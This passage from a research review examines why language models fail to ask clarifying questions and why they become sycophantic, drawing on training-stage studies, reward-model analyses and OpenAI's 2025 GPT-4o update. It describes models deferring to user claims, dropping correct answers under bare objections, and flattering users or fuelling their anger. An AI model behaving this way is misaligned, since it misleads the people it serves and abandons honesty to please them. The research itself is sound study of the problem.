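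The size of the gap depended on the setting. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 10.8%. People asked for clarification in 3.1%, and GPT-3.5 never did. In teaching, however, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. The model's own earlier mistakes cannot explain the gap, because people had written all the earlier messages.

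Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in stages to find out where in training the gap arises. They measured how closely the points where the model asked questions or gave acknowledgements matched the points where people had done so. Supervised fine-tuning did not measurably change the match. Preference training with DPO worsened it for all three kinds of message, and more so the longer the training continued. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human preferences, both DPO and a form of reinforcement learning reduced the match by about 40%.

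A model can have the right signal and still use it badly, like the young cowbirds with attractive songs. Preference training with DPO raised the share of Mistral's messages containing acknowledgements from 12.1% after fine-tuning to 19.1%, but the later acknowledgements coincided less well with those of the human supporters. Shaikh and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary. It then asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its messages, far more than people did, and its timing improved only modestly.

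Two people agreed only weakly on when to acknowledge a message, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After fine-tuning, Mistral's agreement with people was 0.27, so there was hardly any gap in acknowledgements before preference training began. Its agreement on when to ask for clarification was much lower, at 0.12 compared with 0.48 between people, but these figures are uncertain because such requests were rare.

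Shaikh and colleagues found a likely cause in the preference data. In one widely used dataset, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A clarifying question is useful only once the user has answered it, and a rater who compares single replies never sees the answer. A reply that guesses what the user meant therefore looks more helpful than one that asks.

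In this explanation, interaction is missing from post-training, where the model gets a score instead of a partner's answer. The effect of preference training is clearer here than any effect of pretraining, for which the study makes no direct comparison.

These models were from 2023, and newer ones may ask more questions, but that alone would not show that the problem had gone. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) provides a test with 1,740 tasks, about a quarter of which fall into a category that calls for no grounding. This test should identify models that ask too often as well as those that ask too rarely.

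### Tasks that users reveal gradually

Users often leave out part of what they want and add it later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. According to *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), which summarises the results, models performed 39% worse on average, and over 60% worse on some tasks, than when they received everything at once. The models settled on an interpretation before they had all the information, and often could not recover after the user corrected them.

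Laban and colleagues varied the number of pieces from two to eight and found that two were enough to cause the problem. Forgetting may contribute in long conversations, where models can overlook details from the middle, but there is little to forget in such a short one. The models' best attempts became only slightly worse, while their performance varied much more from one attempt to the next. This suggests that they could still do the tasks but did them less reliably.

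The pattern fits the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own unsupported guess as evidence. It also fits Shaikh and colleagues' explanation, because a model that had learned to ask for missing details would have less need to guess. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes. The user in it also has no false beliefs or hidden feelings, only information that the model doesn't have yet.

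Later studies find the same problem, but its severity varies between systems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the test with models that retrieve documents before answering. Some systems lost accuracy as soon as the researchers rewrote the question as a series of clues. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. With some retrieval methods, merging the conversation into a single request closed the gap completely, which suggests that the conversational format had caused it.

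*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and scored models' answers from 0 to 100. By the second follow-up question, GPT-5's average had fallen from 75.2 to 59.0, GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2, and Claude Haiku's by 25 points from 72.3. Some of this decline may not be due to conversation, because patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their first ones.

### Where models succeed with people

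Some apparent failures of theory of mind occur when a model can make the right inference but is too cautious to state it as fact. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 on stories about social blunders. In a typical story of this kind, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits and says she hopes Jill will replace those horrible curtains. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that it could not tell from the story. When asked which was more likely, it correctly chose that she did not know.

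Models are cautious about drawing conclusions from a story, yet they guess what users want. Both habits may come from post-training, if raters dislike unsupported claims about a story and also dislike replies that delay an answer. In that case, neither habit is good evidence that a model fails to understand people.

Models can also pass as human in short live conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people talk by text for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then decide which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a particular persona, people chose it as the human 73% of the time. This is a real social achievement, but the result depended heavily on the persona, and a model can sound like a person for five minutes without finding out what its partner needs.

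Persuasion is a better test of whether a model can adapt to someone. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without it, GPT-4 had no significant advantage. GPT-4 apparently used the information to choose its arguments, which is a kind of functional theory of mind. But adapting an argument to someone's age or politics takes less skill than noticing during a conversation that they have misunderstood.

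### Whether people have the same gap

Adults also fail to use what they know about other people. In *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults* (2003), Keysar, Lin and Barr had participants move objects on a grid at another person's request. Each participant knew that a bag contained a roll of tape, and that the other person did not know this. When that person asked for "the tape", they could only mean a cassette that both could see. Most participants still tried to move the bag at least once. These adults had interacted with other people all their lives, so a similar lapse in a learner does not by itself show that the learner lacked interaction.

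The gap seems smaller in people. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three kinds of question about characters like Mary more consistently than models do. Deaf children who learn to sign late can show the opposite pattern. They often fail false-belief tests but get on normally with their deaf classmates, much as the reasoning model played rock-paper-scissors well while predicting its partner badly. Acting well towards others and answering questions about them are partly separate abilities in people too, and practice in one need not improve the other.

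The models' failures also extend beyond social matters, so they are not selective. LLaMA-3 played badly even when it knew its partner's next move, and several of the other tests require long plans or difficult logic. When a reminder largely corrects the failure, as it did for Claude, the model had the relevant ability but did not use it. A lack of interaction might explain this, but so might ordinary training on questions whose wording already makes clear what to consider.

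The argument that a lack of interaction causes gaps is stronger for grounding, because the benefit of asking a question appears only when somebody answers it. A model could still learn that benefit from written conversations in which a question prevents a mistake. Shaikh and colleagues' results suggest that preference training then weakens some of what the model has learned, by rewarding replies that please a rater before anyone has to rely on them.

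## Sycophancy and where it comes from

Rewards for pleasing a rater are also the usual explanation for sycophancy, but the term covers at least three behaviours that may have different causes. In deference, a model moves towards an answer because the prompt contains a claim that it is right, for example when a user writes "I think the answer is B" above a question whose answer is C. In capitulation, the model first answers C, then drops it because the user objects. Social flattery can occur even when there is no right answer, for example when a man describes shouting at his sister and the model tells him his feelings are understandable without mentioning that he owes her an apology.

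If these behaviours come from missing interaction, they should already be strong in base models, which are trained without any interaction. If they come from feedback, they should appear or grow sharply with preference training. A model could also copy them from ordinary writing or from the example conversations in supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can compare these explanations by testing copies of the same model saved at each stage of training.

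### How preference training can increase agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when developers train a model to earn a learned reward while staying close to the model they started from. In the ideal case, training reweights every possible reply according to its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(βr)

Here r is the reward, and β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

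Suppose a user says something false, and replies that agree earn 1 point more than replies that correct it. With β = 1, the weight of each agreeing reply grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72, relative to the corrections. If the model agreed 40% of the time to begin with, its new rate is

(0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6) ≈ 0.64

If it agreed only 2% of the time, the same calculation would give about 5%. Training of this strength does little harm to a model that already corrects the error reliably, but a lot to one that is undecided. Stronger training removes much of this protection. With β = 3, the undecided model would agree 93% of the time and the reliable one 29%.

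Average rewards don't always determine whether training makes agreement more or less common. Suppose most agreeing replies earn 0.5 points less than corrections, but one in ten is charming enough to earn 3 points more than corrections. Agreement then earns less on average, and very weak training makes it slightly rarer. But with β = 1, training increases the share of charming replies enough to raise agreement from 40% to 63% of all replies.

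The reward usually comes from people comparing pairs of replies. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the difference between two rewards determines how often raters choose the first reply:

P(raters prefer reply 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

An advantage of 1 point means raters choose the agreeing reply 73% of the time. If they choose it only 55% of the time, the advantage is 0.2 points, and with β = 1 agreement rises from 40% to 45%. With β = 5, the same small advantage raises agreement to about 65%.

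Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A supportive reply may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may share the user's mistake. The second problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, so they conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic than using independent raters does.

They also measured how often rewards favour agreement in practice. They added a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions, then instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts, increasingly so as the number of replies grew, and less common on the rest.

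This supports the proposed mechanism, but correction received higher rewards on most prompts. Preference training could therefore raise or lower sycophancy overall, depending on the prompts and the strength of each preference. The theory also explains only how existing agreement grows. Under the formula, a model that never agreed with false claims would never start, so the 40% in the example must come from earlier training.

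Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy with the same limit. They lower the reward for replies that agree with a false claim by just enough to stop preference training from making agreement more common. In the first example, the penalty would be 1 point, and the model would still agree 40% of the time.

### Claims in the prompt

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved copies of open models on multiple-choice questions. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from five lineages, each a base model and the versions trained from it.

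A model may keep its answer because a claim hardly influences it, or because it was very sure to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate the two using the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters. Firmness is how strongly it prefers its own answer to the suggested one before it sees the claim. Push is how much of that preference the claim removes:

firmness = log(P(own answer) / P(suggested answer)) without the claim

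push = firmness − log(P(own answer) / P(suggested answer)) with the claim

Suppose a base model gives C a probability of 80% and B 10%, so its firmness is log(80/10), or about 2.1. When the user suggests B, the probabilities change to 50% and 30%. Firmness falls to 0.5, and the push is the size of that drop, 1.6. A post-trained model that starts at 98% and 0.5% has a firmness of 5.3, so the same push leaves it at 3.7 and it appears unaffected. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its firmness.

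Post-training made the models' preference for their first choice about two to twenty times as large, but changed their accuracy on the main set of questions by only a few percentage points. When the prompt contained a claim, post-trained models switched answers less often than their base models because they preferred their first choice more strongly, not because the claim pushed them less.

Every base model already deferred to claims, and how much it deferred depended on who made them. A professor who specialised in the topic had more influence than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons across all the lineages and four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same claim had more influence on both the base model and its released version.

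Some of this effect isn't social, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing but had at least half as much influence as the professor's statement. The rest is reasonable to learn from text. People who say they think the answer is B are presumably right more often than chance, and specialists more often still, so using their claims helps a model predict what comes next. Deference becomes a fault when the model has better information than the user. Like the "thinks" effect in false-belief tests, the deference probably reflects how people write, and a lack of interaction isn't needed to explain it.

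*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured deference in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt said that an expert endorsed a false answer, the models switched to it in 55% of cases. They switched in 46% of cases when the endorsement came from a random person, and in 17% to 47% when the user believed the answer, depending on how sure the user claimed to be. Saying that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, changed fewer than 1% of answers.

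Instruction tuning made some small models less robust but usually made large ones more robust. Larger base models were firmer than smaller ones, but claims also influenced them slightly more. If larger models can stand in for models trained on more text, deference therefore partly passes the test of persistence. But we would also expect this result if models learn deference from text, since a larger model can learn more about whose claims to trust.

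*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that base models defer. The study tested models with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer. In four of five model families, the base model switched to the wrong answer less than 4% as often as its post-trained version. But these are raw counts, which depend partly on how many questions each model got right without the cue. A model can also move towards an answer without switching to it. The base models' internal activity showed a clearer trace of explicit suggestions than of the other cues.

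The fifth base model, Qwen2.5, switched about one and a half times as often as its post-trained version. Its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues think this may have contributed, although their study can't test the idea. If they are right, a model can pick up the habits of a trained assistant before any post-training of its own.

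### Objections after an answer

Yao and colleagues also tested capitulation. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This objection gives no reason and no alternative. The three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. They dropped at most 20% at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of their firmest answers. (The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter, so they excluded it.)

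Every post-trained model capitulated more often than its base model. The released versions dropped over half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. In Tülu 3, a family of models trained from the Llama 3.1 base, capitulation was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it increased at each stage of post-training. Capitulation can evidently appear without preference training, although preference training can add to it.

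The models changed their answers more often when the user named a different one. "I think the answer is B" changed 12–52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, but 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Most of these models gave up firm answers almost as often as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would keep its firmest answers more often. Post-trained Qwen2.5 came closest to doing so, changing nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

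### Scores at each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reach a different conclusion about base models. They tested three open training pipelines on three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when someone disputes it. In the second, users describe themselves and their beliefs, and the model chooses between two opinions. The third measures social flattery in advice, such as comforting users, avoiding direct guidance and accepting their assumptions without question. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

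| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers dropped | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions matched | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
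| Social flattery | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine cases, the average change was about 0.3 points.

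The 92% figure somewhat overstates the importance of the early stages, because a model that ignored the user's beliefs would still match about half of the opinions. If we count only the amount above 50%, Tülu 3 had reached 83% of its later level before preference training. For OLMo 3, the largest increase on this benchmark after supervised fine-tuning came from the last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. This is surprising, since such rewards don't depend on whether anyone likes the answer.

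Social flattery rose by 27 to 35 points between the base models and the end of supervised fine-tuning. Models became much more likely to comfort users and avoid direct guidance at that stage, while base models already tended to accept users' assumptions. This suggests that models learn much of their flattery by copying examples of how an assistant talks. Yao and colleagues cite a study in which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, those models sided with whichever party was telling the story.

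Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement with a user's opinion, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. In all three pipelines, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. That stage also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But a dataset can produce this activity without teaching the behaviour, and the number of examples is a poor measure of each stage's influence because the two stages train the model differently.

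### Why the results for base models conflict

Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their correct answers, while in Yang and colleagues' tests base models dropped 59–78% of them. Both groups say they are measuring sycophancy, but they put models under very different kinds of pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) uses a third method, on 741 saved copies of models from 30 lineages.

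| | Yao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Huang and Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Multiple-choice questions | Mathematical and medical questions with free answers | Judging whether someone's action was wrong or acceptable |
| First answer | The model's own | The model's own | Written by the researchers |
| Pressure | A bare objection, or another answer | Rebuttals of increasing force, up to a citation | A contrary opinion, or a bare challenge |
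| Second answer | Probabilities of the answer letters | Free text, marked by another AI model | Probabilities of the two verdicts |

The rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' study probably explain part of the difference. In ordinary writing, a correction that comes with reasons and a citation is often right, so a base model could reasonably continue the text as if the correction were right. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the content of the objection matters. When the user named another answer, the Llama 3.1 base model changed about half of its correct answers, however firm they were.

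Base models are also unreliable in conversation even without any pressure. Huang and Cai's tests included a neutral message in which the user says only that they have been looking at the question again. Near the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B reversed 46% of the verdicts after this message. A study that attributed every reversal to the user's objection would therefore overstate the objection's effect. Yang and colleagues removed incoherent answers, but their score doesn't subtract the changes that would have happened without an objection.

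Even after subtracting such changes, Huang and Cai found deference and capitulation before post-training in most lineages. The OLMo 3 7B base model was 54 percentage points more likely to reverse its verdict after a contrary opinion than after the neutral message. So this model does give way to users, as Yang and colleagues found. However, the researchers had written the first verdict, and a model may give up such a verdict more easily than one it reached itself.

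The timing of the increase suggests that the training data caused it. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of a contrary opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when developers introduced data that included instructions. In Apertus, the effect stayed low throughout pretraining, then rose from 10 to 27 points with supervised fine-tuning. A third model, K2-Horizon, already yielded to contrary opinions in the earliest available copy. Only some base models, therefore, learn to yield before post-training begins, so the two earlier studies may disagree partly because they tested different models.

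Between the base model and the released version, the effect changed by a median of 11 points, falling in some lineages and rising in others. But post-training largely determined which questions a model reversed its answer on. In one story, someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user's contrary opinion raised the chance of a reversal from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own version, which shares the same Llama 3.1 base.

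Huang and Cai measured how well an earlier copy of a model predicts where the released version will give in to pressure, beyond what its behaviour without pressure predicts. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement. Base models had a median score of 0.03, while copies saved after preference training with DPO generally scored between 0.78 and 0.97. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the average hardly changes. This weakens Yang and colleagues' case that preference training plays only a secondary role.

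### Sycophancy copied from other models

Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on the effects of feedback indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading models, which had already been through preference training, wrote much of the example data in these pipelines. If those models flattered their users, a new model could learn flattery from the examples before receiving any feedback itself.

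In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found something similar in preference training. They asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged it in 11 ways. It gave up 12% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points for roughly the same stage, but their rebuttals had already overturned 60.5% of answers before that stage. A test with such strong pressure may not detect that a model has become more likely to give in to weak objections.

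About half of the DPO data paired a preferred reply from a large Qwen model with a rejected reply from a small one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave up 35% of its answers. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

The data contained almost no conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave way. Preferred replies agreed with the user about as often (5.9%) as rejected ones (6.4%). When only one reply in a pair accepted a user's false assumption, that reply was preferred just 10.6% of the time. So the sycophancy in this case can't have come from a simple reward for agreement, the mechanism in Shapira and colleagues' theory. The student model seems to have learned it from many small differences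 between the two Qwen models' replies. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples had little effect.

How developers choose the replies seems to matter more than whether they use DPO. DPO on Tülu 3's original data, which drew on many models, slightly reduced the model's capitulation. When Blank and colleagues replaced the replies with ones from the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled. Training on the preferred replies without the rejected ones for contrast produced less than half of the increase seen in OLMo 3.

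The reversed labels almost eliminated capitulation using fixed text, with no partner for the model to respond to, so removing it doesn't require interaction. But Blank and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the 0.6% capitulation rate could reflect either good judgement or a tendency to keep its answers even when they are wrong.

A good conversational partner should give way to a sound objection and resist an empty one. Yao and colleagues found no model that held firm against bare objections, gave proper weight to who was speaking, and responded according to how sure it had been. Models might learn to do all three by practising with partners who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, or from written arguments that make clear who turned out to be right. None of these studies compares the two methods.

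### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product followed a change to the rewards used in training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released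 the update because the other results were good.

This is good evidence that feedback can make a model more sycophantic, because the change appeared within a single update. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. The case also shows why reactions from real users are not enough to make a model a better conversational partner. Users may like bad advice and click thumbs-up before they see its results.

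OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, but the problem has continued across the industry. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports research by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established climate facts. Губайловский's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had got worse, including the tendency to agree with users. Training text and feedback both increased over the same period, so we can't tell from this trend which of them made sycophancy worse.

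### The comparison with over-friendly children

A chatbot that praises everyone resembles, on the surface, the children from institutions who approach strangers as readily as people they know. This resemblance doesn't show that both became indiscriminately eager to please because they lacked responsive company early on. Researchers measured the children's over-friendliness with interviews that didn't cover whether a child gave up correct beliefs or flattered people. A typical chatbot also has no caregivers, so it can't fail to prefer them to strangers.

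Models don't defer to everyone equally either. Even base models give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But when challenged, many post-trained models give up firm answers about as readily as uncertain ones. Unlike the children, who fail to distinguish between people, these models fail to weigh the objection.

The order of events also differs. The children's over-friendliness followed a severe lack of responsive care. Base models have had the least interaction of any models, yet they scored lowest on social flattery and on matching users' opinions. Both increased when models began to learn from examples of helpful assistants. The best evidence for the parallel with the children is that all three of Yang and colleagues' base models abandoned more correct answers than their fine-tuned versions did, but they might have changed some of those answers without any objection.

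The two problems also differ in how easily they change. Many of the Romanian adoptees were still over-friendly after about 20 years in good homes. OLMo 3 gave up either 35% of its correct answers or almost none, depending on whether the preferred and rejected replies were swapped in one stage of training.

The parallel between these children and sycophantic models is stronger if the children learned to approach every adult because their caregivers kept changing. A model whose raters reward agreement likewise learns to agree with whoever is asking. But nobody has established that the children learned it this way, and a reward for agreement can't explain sycophancy in OLMo 3, whose preference data didn't favour agreement. Where the parallel holds, the learner has adapted to the responses it received, and the problem lies in what those responses rewarded.

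## How training through interaction changes social behaviour

Preference training can teach a model to please its raters. This may be because the raters reward the wrong things, or because rating a reply is a poor substitute for answering it. Researchers have also trained models through fuller interaction, using conversations with simulated users or copies of the model, or ratings from the people the models talk to. These experiments come closest to testing whether interaction fills the gaps left by learning from text.

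### How much interaction RLHF contains

A toddler says "wawa", and her father hands her a cup of milk. She pushes it away, spilling some on him, and he tries water instead. Her word changed what he did next, his misunderstanding had an unpleasant consequence for him, and he will probably guess better tomorrow.

In standard preference training, raters rarely experience the consequences of the responses they prefer. For example, a rater who prefers bad travel advice doesn't miss a flight because of it. The table compares a child's exchange, standard preference training, and two fuller kinds of training.

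| | Child and caregiver | Standard preference training | Training with simulated users | Training on users' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who responds? | Someone who knows the child | A paid rater, or a program that predicts ratings | A program playing a user | The user |
| Does the learner's turn change the next one? | Yes | Seldom, because raters mostly judge single replies | Yes | Yes, if the conversation continues |
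| Do the consequences fall on the partner? | Yes | No | No | Yes, but often after the rating |
| Does the partner adapt? | Yes, over minutes and years | No | Only within a conversation | Yes |

The last row covers more than reacting to a single remark. According to *Look Who's Talking NOW!*, caregivers notice which ways of speaking please a baby. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) describes the psychologist Jerome Bruner's account of scaffolding, in which the caregiver gradually helps less and demands more as the child improves.

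Some preference training contains more interaction than the table shows. In one project, the raters chatted with the model, so its replies affected what they wrote next. But the model learned later from the raters' choices, not from their replies.

### What a score can teach

Feedback can change behaviour even when it doesn't come from a person. In *Did I just do that?*, Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021) put six-month-olds in front of an iPad that showed colourful shapes when the babies made a sound. Within five minutes, the babies were making sounds more often. People's responses can also change the kind of sounds babies make, as in the babbling experiment with mothers. *An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation* describes a similar result with eight-month-olds.

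RLHF resembles the iPad in that the model gets a signal but no reply. But the signal depends on human judgement, and a relatively small amount of it can have a large effect. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues compared davinci, an early GPT-3 model trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-003, a related model trained with RLHF. The models had to continue fragments such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People often choose "are" because of the nearby plural.

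The types of sentence that were difficult for the base model were unrelated to those that were difficult for people (a correlation of −0.04). For the RLHF-trained model, the correlation was 0.86. The model became more like people partly by making the same mistakes. On sentences like the one about the dog, which people found hardest, its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.28.

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues doubt that feedback causes these mistakes in people. They suggest that the base model had already learned the errors from text but seldom produced them, and that raters may have unconsciously preferred replies containing them. This explanation is speculative. The experiment used one pair of models, now old, with one completion per item, and the two models may have differed in more than RLHF. It shows that training on ratings may partly override habits learned from far more text, but it does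 not show that a model learns anything from having a partner.

### Simulated parents

Parents rarely correct a child's grammar, but their responses may still show whether the child spoke correctly. Researchers call a parent's signals of understanding ("okay") or confusion ("what?") communicative feedback. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues cite experiments in which adults learning an artificial language needed feedback to master some complex structures, although that feedback told them directly whether they were right.

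In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) tested several kinds of caregiver response separately, which nobody could do with real children. They first trained small language models on 0.1, 1 or 10 million words of speech addressed to children. They then used transcripts of real family conversations to train reward models that predict, from what a child says, how a caregiver would respond. Finally, they rewarded the language models for sentences likely to get a favourable response. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a sentence was grammatical.

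| Rewarded response | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence structure ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Doesn't ask for clarification ("huh?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledges what the child said ("okay") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Shows positive emotion ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

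Parents probably reuse a child's sentence structure more often when it is correct, so rewarding reuse favours correct sentences even if parents don't intend to teach grammar. Rewarding responses close to the child's meaning may have backfired because parents also stay close to that meaning when they rephrase a mistake. Rewarding positive emotion made sentences longer, which gave the models more chances to make mistakes.

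These rewards changed what the models produced but didn't reliably help them choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. A reward aimed directly at grammatical errors improved both their output and their choices. The models never received replies from the "caregivers", only a number predicting their response. The experiment therefore shows that parents' responses contain information a learner can use, but not whether the learner has to be in the conversation to get it.

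*Wanting to be Understood* (Xu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the conversation too. The researchers trained a tiny model on about 725,000 words of parents' speech to babies, then had it talk to Google's Gemini, which played the parent, for 25 turns per conversation. In a separate role as a teacher, Gemini scored how easy each of the "child" model's utterances was to understand. The child model's parameters changed after every five utterances, so it learned during the conversation.

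After the conversations, the model's utterances were easier to understand and more like those of real children, but its grammar and grasp of word meanings had not consistently improved. On a test of adding the right endings to invented words, as in "two wugs", it got five of 11 items right before the conversations and four afterwards. Xu and colleagues conclude that interaction may matter more for using language than for learning its structure.

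This would be the kind of selective effect the deprivation argument predicts, but the evidence for it is weak. Gemini's scores were both the reward and the measure of success, so the model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly. On a sample of utterances, GPT-4's scores agreed only moderately with Gemini's (a correlation of 0.57). The increasing similarity to real children's speech is better evidence, because the reward did not measure it.

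In another experiment, fixed examples worked better than rewards for the model's own replies. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* tested whether a small model could tell a child's real reply to a parent from a random one of the same length. After pretraining on family conversations, the model was right 64.3% of the time. DPO on pairs of real and random replies raised this to 68.4%. When the model instead wrote its own replies and a program scored them, it was right 60.6–63.7% of the time, depending on the reward. DPO had an advantage because it trained the model on almost exactly what the test measured. But the result shows that rewarding a learner's own behaviour can work worse than giving it good examples when the reward is only approximate.

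### Simulated users

For large models, a more practical question is whether interaction teaches them to find out what a user wants. The best-known attempt is by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*. They changed what the reward measures, so that a reply earns credit for how the conversation goes afterwards:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + rating for engagement)

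To calculate this, GPT-4o-mini played a user with a goal that the assistant could not see, and continued the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides a complete program that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, neither of which the user asked for. The other reply asks what the user needs. A judge that rates immediate helpfulness prefers the first reply. The second scores much higher under the new reward, because the user's answer leads to a program that works. This addresses the problem that Shaikh and colleagues found in preference data, where raters never see the result of a clarifying question.

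Wu and colleagues trained some versions of Llama-3.1-8B only on recorded conversations between an assistant and a simulated user, using the new reward to select the best replies. Other versions had this training and then trained further in live conversations with the simulated user. The table shows their results on three tasks.

| Training | Similarity to target document | Code passing all tests (%) | Maths answers correct (%) |
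|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| None, but told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on records | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| The same, then live reinforcement learning | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
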